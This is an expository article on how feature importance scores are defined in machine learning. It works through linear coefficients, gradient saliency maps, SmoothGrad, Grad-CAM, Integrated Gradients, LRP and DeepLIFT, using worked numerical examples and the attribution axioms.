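# Feature importance scores in machine learning: how they are defined and what they mean

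## What a feature importance score is, and how it grew out of linear models

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input to a machine-learning model mattered, either to a single output or to the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The input may be a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. People compute these scores to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a watermark in a photograph, or to look for unnoticed associations in the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, who criticise how people use the scores, call feature scoring the predominant approach in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people (*Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2026).

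A trained model can be treated as a function from features to a number. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a neural network that takes a critical-care patient's age, pre-existing conditions and other characteristics, and outputs a number predicting whether the patient will die. The model also contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are close to the known outcomes of past patients. A model with several outputs can be treated as a separate function for each one. For example, an image classifier outputs one number for "dog" and another for "cat", and a pixel's importance score always refers to one of these outputs.

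An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to answer "which features mattered, and by how much?" for a single output (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write it as φ(x, f), where the attribution method φ takes an input x with d features and a model f, and returns d numbers. This definition specifies only the format, so even a rule that gave every feature a score of 7 would satisfy it. Whether a score is informative therefore depends on the rule used to compute it.

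In the hospital model, age can have a local score or a global one. A local score applies to the prediction for one patient. Age might have a large score for a woman of 90 and a score near zero for a man of 60. A global score is a single number for age that describes the model's behaviour across all the patients in a dataset.

Most scoring methods work on a model that has already been trained, so the literature calls them "post hoc". The analyst leaves the parameters unchanged and either feeds altered inputs to the model and records the outputs, or computes something from the parameters directly. The scores therefore describe the function the model learned, even where its predictions are wrong. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from interpretability and from causal questions. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model from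 its structure alone. The causal question is what an outside intervention on a feature would do.

### Three readings of a linear model

Feature importance is ambiguous even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so the size of modern networks is not the only reason features are hard to score. In *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, Rousseeuw (2024) asks whether a linear prediction is explainable at all. He grants that the formula is simple, but asks how anyone can tell which of its terms were mainly responsible for the prediction.

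Suppose a lender scores loan applications with f = 3·income − 2·debt, where both features are in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 4. The average applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 4. The model's output is −5 for this applicant and −2 for the average one. At least three pairs of numbers have some claim to be the importance of income and debt:

| Score | Income | Debt | What it measures |
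|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | −2 | Change in the output for one more unit of the feature |
| Coefficient × value | 3 | −8 | The feature's part of the output, −5 |
| Coefficient × (value − average) | −3 | 0 | The feature's part of the gap between this applicant and the average one, −3 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The coefficients show which entry on the form moves the output more per unit, which is income. The products show how the total of −5 came about, and there debt dominates. The last row shows why the applicant's score is below the typical one: her debt is exactly average, so the whole shortfall comes from her income. Income's contribution is positive in the products but negative in the last row, since it adds 3 points to her total but leaves her 3 points below the average applicant.

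Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same point with investments. Their model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The next dollar adds more if it goes into the second investment, which has the larger coefficient. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products of coefficient and investment are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. (They call the coefficients a "local" attribution and the products a "global" one, which differs from how those words are used above.) Other terms vary between papers too. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) reserves "importance" for the coefficient and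 uses "influence" for the comparison with the average.

Each of the three scores also depends on something that has little to do with the model. Coefficients depend on the units of measurement. Rousseeuw gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 times its top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 times its length in metres, plus 0.063 times its engine displacement in cubic centimetres, minus 206.9. Length has the largest coefficient. If displacement is measured in litres instead, its coefficient becomes 63, now the largest, although every prediction stays the same. The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, so that all the features are on a common scale. Rousseeuw points out that this fails for categories such as the purpose of a loan. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that even on a common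 scale, a coefficient can be used as a feature's importance only when the features are uncorrelated.

The products do not change with the unit, but they do depend on which value is coded as zero. If an image file codes black as 0 and white as 1, a black pixel always has a product of zero, however large its coefficient. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes, a zero product means only that the pixel's term added nothing to the sum, and the pixel may still be important. If we reverse the coding so that black is 1, and adjust the model to give the same outputs, the black pixel has a nonzero product even though the picture has not changed.

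Neither change affects contributions measured relative to the average, but these contributions depend on which group is averaged. If the lender compares the applicant with people whose loans it approved, and their average income is 3 and average debt 2, her contributions become −6 for income and −4 for debt. Debt now explains 4 of the 10 points between her and the average approved applicant, although it explained none of the gap between her and the average applicant.

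The difference is clearest when a score is zero. A zero coefficient means the linear model ignores that feature for everybody, whereas a zero contribution relative to the average may only mean that this person has a typical value of a feature the model uses heavily, as with the applicant's debt. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) classify definitions of importance by what has to be true for a feature to count as irrelevant. A feature can be irrelevant because it has no statistical association with the outcome, because it adds no information to the other features, because leaving it out does not harm prediction, or because intervening on it would not affect the outcome. They do not look for one correct definition among these, which seems right, since the question of importance has three answers even for the lender's model, where the formula is fully known.

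Local scores can also be combined into a global one. For every case in a dataset, Rousseeuw computes each feature's contribution relative to the average, then uses the standard deviation of those contributions as the feature's global score. In a model of fuel consumption fitted to 297 cars, weight scores highest, followed by acceleration time, fuel type and which wheels the engine drives. The same contributions also explain single cases. In a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applications, one model gives the first applicant a more than 90% chance of repaying. She is a woman in her sixties who wants a small, short-term loan to buy a television, and all her contributions are above average except the one from a high interest rate.

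### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians debated these questions long before machine learning researchers did. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) describes three kinds of importance that Achen distinguished in a 1982 book on regression, the method of fitting linear models to data. "Theoretical importance" is the raw coefficient, provided the feature has a natural scale. "Level importance" is the coefficient times the feature's mean; for the lender's average applicant, it would be 6 for income and −8 for debt. "Dispersion importance" is the coefficient after rescaling by standard deviations. Achen thought people seldom had a reason to want it, though they reported it widely. In 1989, Kruskal and Majors surveyed a sample of articles on relative importance from fields as varied as chemistry, banking and history. Researchers in different fields kept reinventing the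 same measures. After reviewing the measures, Grömping concludes that none has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are useful for a crude assessment.

Researchers then developed importance scores for models that have no coefficients. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much accuracy the forest lost. This score was global, and explanations of single predictions came later. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, divided a prediction among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 for cooperative games.

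In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman produced saliency maps for image classifiers. These maps show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel affects the output. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input and reports the small model's coefficients. They illustrated it with a diagnosis of flu, in which sneezing and headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue counted against. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of ways to compute or approximate Shapley's division. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations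 (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits that paper and its accompanying software with making the approach popular, seven years after Štrumbelj and Kononenko had brought it to machine learning.

When applied to a linear model, the newer methods give scores based on its coefficients. A saliency map gives the absolute values of the coefficients. Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference, gives each coefficient times the feature's value, as Ancona and colleagues showed. SHAP gives the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, provided the features are independent of one another; Lundberg and Lee derive this and note that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had found it earlier. For the lender's applicant, a saliency map would give scores of 3 and 2, Integrated Gradients 3 and −8, and SHAP −3 and 0. So much of the disagreement between modern methods comes from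 an ambiguity that already exists in linear models, where it is easier to see.

### A function with an interaction

Nonlinear models add a difficulty of their own, and a very small function is enough to show it. The running example from here on is

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2²

at the point x1 = 1, x2 = 3. The first term is 2·1 = 2 and the second is 1·3² = 9, so the output is 11.

In the lender's model, one more unit of income adds 3 points regardless of debt. Here, one more unit of x1 adds 2 points when x2 is 0 and 6 points when x2 is 2, so x1 has no single coefficient. The products fail as well, because they require each term to belong to one feature. Of the 11 points, 2 belong to x1, but the other 9 come from a term that contains both features and is zero if either feature is zero. Statisticians call this an interaction.

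The formula does not determine how to divide the 9 between x1 and x2. One could argue for an equal split, since the term needs both, or for giving x2 more, since it is squared and has the larger value. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this problem for the methods they compared, which include Integrated Gradients and replacing one feature at a time with zero. On a linear model, these methods all agree, and the scores of any group of features add up to exactly the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. When the model is not linear, none of the methods can guarantee this for groups of every size, because one number per feature cannot represent an effect that two features have only together.

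## Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient score extends the idea of a coefficient to nonlinear models. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The score for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi at the given input, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the features.

For f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2², the derivative is 2 + x2² for x1 and 2·x1·x2 for x2, so the scores at (1, 3) are 11 and 6. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by 0.11, which is 11 times the step. Raising x2 from 3 to 3.01 increases it by 0.0601, about 6 times the step. The score is only a rough guide for bigger steps. Raising x2 from 3 to 4 increases the output by 7, and lowering x2 from 3 to 2 decreases it by 5, while the score predicts a change of 6 in both cases. The scores also don't divide the output between the features, since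 they sum to 17 and the output is 11.

Like coefficients, gradients depend on units. Suppose the analyst measures x2 in tens, so that its value is 0.3 instead of 3, and rewrites the model as 2·x1 + 100·x1·x2² to keep every output the same. One unit of x2 is now ten times as large, so the score of x2 rises from 6 to 60. The score of x1 is still 11, so the two features switch ranks. The pixels of an image all share one scale, so this matters less for images than for a table that mixes ages with incomes.

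Gradients are quick to compute. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find how each parameter affects it. The same procedure, with the parameters held fixed, also gives the derivatives for the input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that this typically takes one forward and one backward pass, but requires access to the parameters and a differentiable model. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output jumps at certain thresholds and is flat everywhere else.

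### From gradients to heatmaps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into saliency maps with the following recipe:

1. Give the image to a trained classifier and choose a class, such as "dog". The network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The map explains the score.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the image. This produces a derivative for each of the three colour channels of every pixel.
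3. Ignore the signs and keep the largest of each pixel's three numbers. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets 0.7.
4. Draw the results as a picture in which brighter pixels have higher values.

The bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. They tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network, trained only on image labels, was wrong on 46.4% of test images when allowed five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner. So the maps carry information about where objects are, but the test doesn't show which pixels the network relied on, because a box around a dog counts as correct even if the network relied on the lead.

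The third step also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that dropping the signs gave clearer maps for photographs. They suggested this was because a white ball on a dark background produces positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background produces negative ones, though both are evidence of a ball. For handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative. They also recommended capping the most extreme values, for example at the 99th percentile, because a few very large gradients can leave the rest of the map almost black. Depending on how signs and extreme values are handled, two maps of the same gradients can look quite different.

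### Three changes to the recipe

Raw gradient maps are speckled. This may be an accurate picture of a network that relies on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved gradually between two images that a person could not tell apart, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

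SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and each ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the running example, with σ = 1 and many noisy copies of the input, x1 scores 12 and x2 scores 6. The score of x1 rises from 11 because the derivative with respect to x1 contains x2², which averages 10 over the copies instead of 9. SmoothGrad thus describes a neighbourhood of the input whose size depends on σ.

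For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred the maps produced when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, so their results show that the maps are tidier but not that they are more accurate. The noise can also create errors by pushing pixels outside the valid range. A white pixel, for example, may become brighter than white, a value that never occurred in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports probabilities as high as 12.6% that a noisy value falls outside the valid range.

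Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. An earlier method, the "deconvnet", ignores the unit's input and blocks negative signals instead. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

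| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not compute a true gradient. Its scores can even have the wrong sign. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x) outputs −2x for positive x, so its gradient is −2 and raising x lowers the output. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal to the second unit and keeps the positive signal to the first, so it gives x a score of +1.

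Sharp maps may also depend little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. They wanted maps that differed between classes, so they stopped the backward pass before it reached the pixels. Other researchers have since checked guided backpropagation maps by randomising a network's parameters to see whether the map changes.

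Their method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of network that scans an image for patterns. Such a layer holds many small grids, often 14 by 14, and each grid records how strongly one internal feature is present at each location. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the grid's cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

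Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of grid k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Suppose two grids have weights 2 and −4. A location where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2·3 − 4·1 = 2. A location where their values are 1 and 2 gets 2·1 − 4·2 = −6, which is then set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because those locations probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

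Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The result is blurry because each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. Multiplying the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map restores fine detail, such as the cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues call the product Guided Grad-CAM. In their own test of drawing boxes around objects, with one guess per image, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the method of Simonyan and colleagues on the same network.

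Stretching the grid assumes that each cell still corresponds to its own part of the image. Convolutional networks tend to preserve this correspondence, but vision transformers may not, because they divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence one another. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) had to make this assumption explicitly when they adapted Grad-CAM to a vision transformer in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

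### Saturation

A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature produced the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect. Yet x is the only feature, and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

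The score of 0 correctly shows that a slight change in x would not matter here. It is misleading only if read as a measure of how much x contributed. Similarly, when a network has found so much evidence of a dog that it no longer needs any single patch of fur, every patch can have a small gradient. Flat regions also occur before a feature has had any effect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) works through a case in which the input to a ReLU is −2. The output and all the gradients are zero, although a moderate change in the features would switch the unit on.

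SmoothGrad helps only if some of the noisy copies land on the sloping part of the function. At x = 2 with σ = 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.16. With σ = 0.2, almost none do, and the score is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients partly in response to this problem.

### Class scores and probabilities

Another difficulty concerns which output the gradient describes. A classifier turns its class scores S into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

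p(dog) = e^S(dog) / (e^S(dog) + e^S(cat) + …)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^g(x), which cancels. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score, and g can be any differentiable function.

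For example, let a classifier compute S(cat) = 3·x1 + x2 and S(dog) = x1 + 2·x2, and let x3 be a pixel in the corner that neither score uses. Adding 50·x3 to both scores gives a second classifier that makes exactly the same predictions. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, the gradients are:

| Output explained | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score, first classifier | 3 | 1 | 0 |
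| Cat score, second classifier | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| Cat probability, either classifier | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

A heatmap of the second classifier's cat score would show one bright pixel in the corner, even though that pixel has no influence on whether the classifier answers "cat" or "dog". The first classifier's cat score is also misleading, because raising x2 adds 1 to the cat score but 2 to the dog score, which makes "cat" less likely. A bright pixel in a map of one class score therefore shows only that the pixel affects that score, and it may affect the other scores as much or more.

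This argument shows what could happen, but the gradient maps of ordinary networks are not arbitrary and often pick out objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because training, as a by-product, makes the scores also encode what typical images of each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of one network to strengthen or weaken this by-product, using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They then deleted the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least important and recorded the accuracy. Gradients from the strengthened version identified unimportant pixels better. They even identified the original network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. This supports the view that score gradients partly reflect what a class looks like rather than how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to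 avoid maps based on score gradients where they can.

One alternative is to take the gradient of the probability. The 2009 paper *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* already did so, four years before Simonyan and colleagues chose scores. Their stated reason, given for a related technique that generates a typical image of a class, was that a network can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the others. For Grad-CAM, before negative values are removed, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a formula that also holds for plain gradients:

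gradient of p(c) = p(c) · Σ p(k) · [gradient of S(c) − gradient of S(k)]

The sum runs over every class k other than c. Any function shared by all the class scores cancels in each difference, so the map shows what favours "cat" over the other classes, with the most probable of those classes counting most.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by repeating experiments that Wang and Wang had published in 2022. They changed the pixels of images very slightly in the direction of each kind of gradient. Following the gradient of the correct class's score raised that score, while following the comparison raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. They also used photographs of birds for which the network had two plausible answers. The less likely answer had an average probability of 0.29 relative to the other. When they blurred everything except the regions that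 Grad-CAM marked in favour of the less likely answer, its relative probability rose to 0.46 with the score version and 0.76 with the probability version. The probability version is therefore better for explaining why the network chooses one bird over another.

Researchers still disagree about which output to use in general. Sarpong and Commey use the score. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, favour probabilities, but think Grad-CAM may do better with scores, because the gradients of a probability shrink towards zero as the network becomes certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, reports that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities, and that results for plain gradients were mixed.

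The shrinking doesn't change how pixels rank within a single gradient map, because every pixel's value is multiplied by the same factor. With two classes, that factor is p·(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. But small errors can outweigh such tiny values, as Srinivas and Fleuret warn for the closely related gradients of the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They also show that those gradients can be manipulated. Adding a ripple such as 0.001·sin(10,000·x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Averaging over noise wider than the ripple, as SmoothGrad does, would remove most of that effect.

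## Contributions measured from a baseline

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature. A contribution is the part of the output that a feature accounts for, and measuring it requires comparing the input with another one, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues liken this comparison to everyday blame, in which people implicitly compare an outcome with what would have happened without the thing they hold responsible. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image.

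In the running example, let the baseline be (0, 0), where f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² equals 0. The output at (1, 3) is 11, so there are 11 points to divide between x1 and x2.

### Three ways to divide 11 points

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, much as a linear model multiplies a coefficient by a value. It gives x1 a score of 11·1 = 11 and x2 a score of 6·3 = 18. The scores add up to 29, far more than the output, because the function is steeper at (1, 3) than along the path from (0, 0). The score can also jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). As x increases from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, but the score rises from 0 to 10.01.

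Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 11 to 0, so x1 scores 11. Setting x2 to 0 lowers it from 11 to 2, so x2 scores 9. The scores sum to 20 because both include the 9 points from the term x1·x2², which becomes 0 when either feature is set to 0.

Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network that outputs x1 + x2 up to a maximum of 1. At (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. The gradients at (1, 1) are also zero.

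Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + a·(x − x′) ) da

Here a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the running example the line passes through the points (a, 3a), where the derivatives are 2 + 9a² for x1 and 2·a·3a = 6a² for x2. The scores are therefore:

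x1: 1 · ∫₀¹ (2 + 9a²) da = 2 + 3 = 5

x2: 3 · ∫₀¹ 6a² da = 3 · 2 = 6

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Gradient times input | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| Occlusion | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The scores add up to 11 because Integrated Gradients divides the output change on each tiny step of the line among the features. Each feature gets its derivative times its movement, and these products sum to the output change for that step. In the network with a maximum of 1, the output rises only during the first half of the line, and each feature scores 0.5. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect its score. Measuring x2 in tens multiplies its gradient by ten but divides the distance by ten, so its score is still 6.

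Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With one point, at the input itself, the result is gradient times input. With 10 points the scores in the running example are 5.47 and 6.93, and with 100 they are 5.05 and 6.09. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the scores add up to the right total, and using more points if they don't.

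They also used the method to find faults in models. A network that predicted the activity of molecules gave identical scores to several atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the word "charles" counted as evidence that a question needed a yes/no answer.

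### Passing the output back through the layers

Two other methods start from the output and divide it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until they reach the features. This takes a single backward pass. Suppose a network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), output = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1)

At the input (3, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the output is 1.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and require every layer to pass on the same total. Their basic rule for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the relevance of unit j among its inputs in proportion to what each one sent forward:

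relevance passed from j to i = [ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕ·wₕⱼ ] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. In the example, the output unit has a relevance of 1. It received 3 from h1 and −1 from h2, a total of 2, so h1 gets 3/2 = 1.5 and h2 gets −1/2 = −0.5. Each of these units depends on only one feature, so x1 scores 1.5 and x2 scores −0.5.

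This calculation leaves out the constant −1 in the output unit. If the constant counts towards the total, x1 scores 3, x2 scores −1, and the constant receives the remaining −1. Gradient times input also gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1. Shrikumar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the original LRP rules match gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability.

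Such adjustments are needed because the shares become very large when positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues give one rule that adds a small number to the denominator and another that treats positive and negative amounts separately. If the analyst gives all the weight to positive amounts, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a heatmap labelled "LRP" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

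DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input, their term for the baseline. Its "Rescale" rule replaces each unit's derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum entering the output unit rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. The input x1 has changed by 3, so it scores 3·1/2 = 1.5, while x2 has changed by 1 and enters with a minus sign, so it scores −0.5. Because the ratio covers the whole change from the reference, it can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero.

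The Rescale rule has trouble when one feature's effect depends on another feature. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), both it and Integrated Gradients give the whole output of 1 to x1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the output would also be 0 if x2 were 0. Their "RevealCancel" rule handles positive and negative changes separately and gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Both are defensible, because x1 alone limits the output at (1, 3), but the output could not have reached 1 without x2.

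Shrikumar and colleagues showed the difference by training a network on simulated DNA to recognise sequences that contained two patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less, even though both patterns were necessary. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

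Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method was best, because a strange heatmap may reflect a fault in the model or a fault in the method. Instead they listed axioms, properties that any good method should have:

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline | Occlusion, which gives 20 instead of 11 |
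| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero | Plain gradients, which are zero wherever the function is flat |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function ignores scores zero | Dividing the total equally among all features |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function have the same scores | LRP and DeepLIFT |
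| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores | Occlusion scores rescaled to the correct total |
| Symmetry | Two features have equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline | Moving the features from baseline to input one at a time, in a fixed order |

Implementation invariance is the least obvious of these. Moving the constant in the two-layer network above to the first layer changes the output formula to ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but at (3, 1) LRP and DeepLIFT give x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −1, instead of 1.5 and −0.5. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues consider score differences between equivalent networks undesirable because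 training can reach the same function with different parameters. That is a good reason if the scores are meant to describe the function, but someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output might expect the two networks to get different scores.

Linearity excludes some rules that look reasonable. For example, rescaling the occlusion scores of the running example to add up to 11 gives 6.05 for x1 and 4.95 for x2. Applied to each term separately, the same rule gives 2 and 0 for 2·x1, and 4.5 and 4.5 for x1·x2², for totals of 6.5 and 4.5. Linearity requires these totals to match the original scores. Changing one feature at a time can violate the symmetry axiom. If x1 changes first when the product x1·x2 moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the product stays at 0 until x2 changes, so x2 gets the full score of 1 even though the features play identical roles.

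### How far the axioms narrow the choice

Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine three of these axioms: completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity. They prove that the first two already determine the scores of any function of a single feature, since that feature must get the whole difference. In the running example, x1 must therefore get the 2 points from the term 2·x1. Linearity allows us to score the other term separately, so every method that obeys all three axioms must give

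x1: 2 + s and x2: 9 − s

where s is x1's share of the 9 points from the interaction. The three axioms don't determine s. Integrated Gradients sets it to 3. Moving x1 first and then x2 sets it to 0, and the reverse order sets it to 9.

Their main theorem applies to all smooth functions. Any method that satisfies the three axioms gives scores equal to the gradient at a chosen point times the distance from the baseline, plus the scores it gives to a remainder that reflects the function's curvature. If the method also gives similar scores to similar functions, and all features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder's scores are at most L·d·M/2 in size. Here d is the number of features, M is the function's greatest curvature, and L measures how much the method's scores can change when the function changes. For a linear function, M is zero, so all such methods give the same scores.

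Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive because they push every method towards gradient times input, and perhaps towards its faults. Their conclusion holds for nearly linear functions. For a strongly curved function of thousands of pixels, however, the limit can be too large to restrict the scores much. Even with two features, gradient times input gives scores of 11 and 18, while Integrated Gradients gives 5 and 6.

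The axioms also turned out to be weaker than Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed. They stated that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b), linearity and implementation invariance. They based this on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that neither condition holds for neural networks. They also show that the claim is false if paths are restricted, as in the theorem, to those that never double back.

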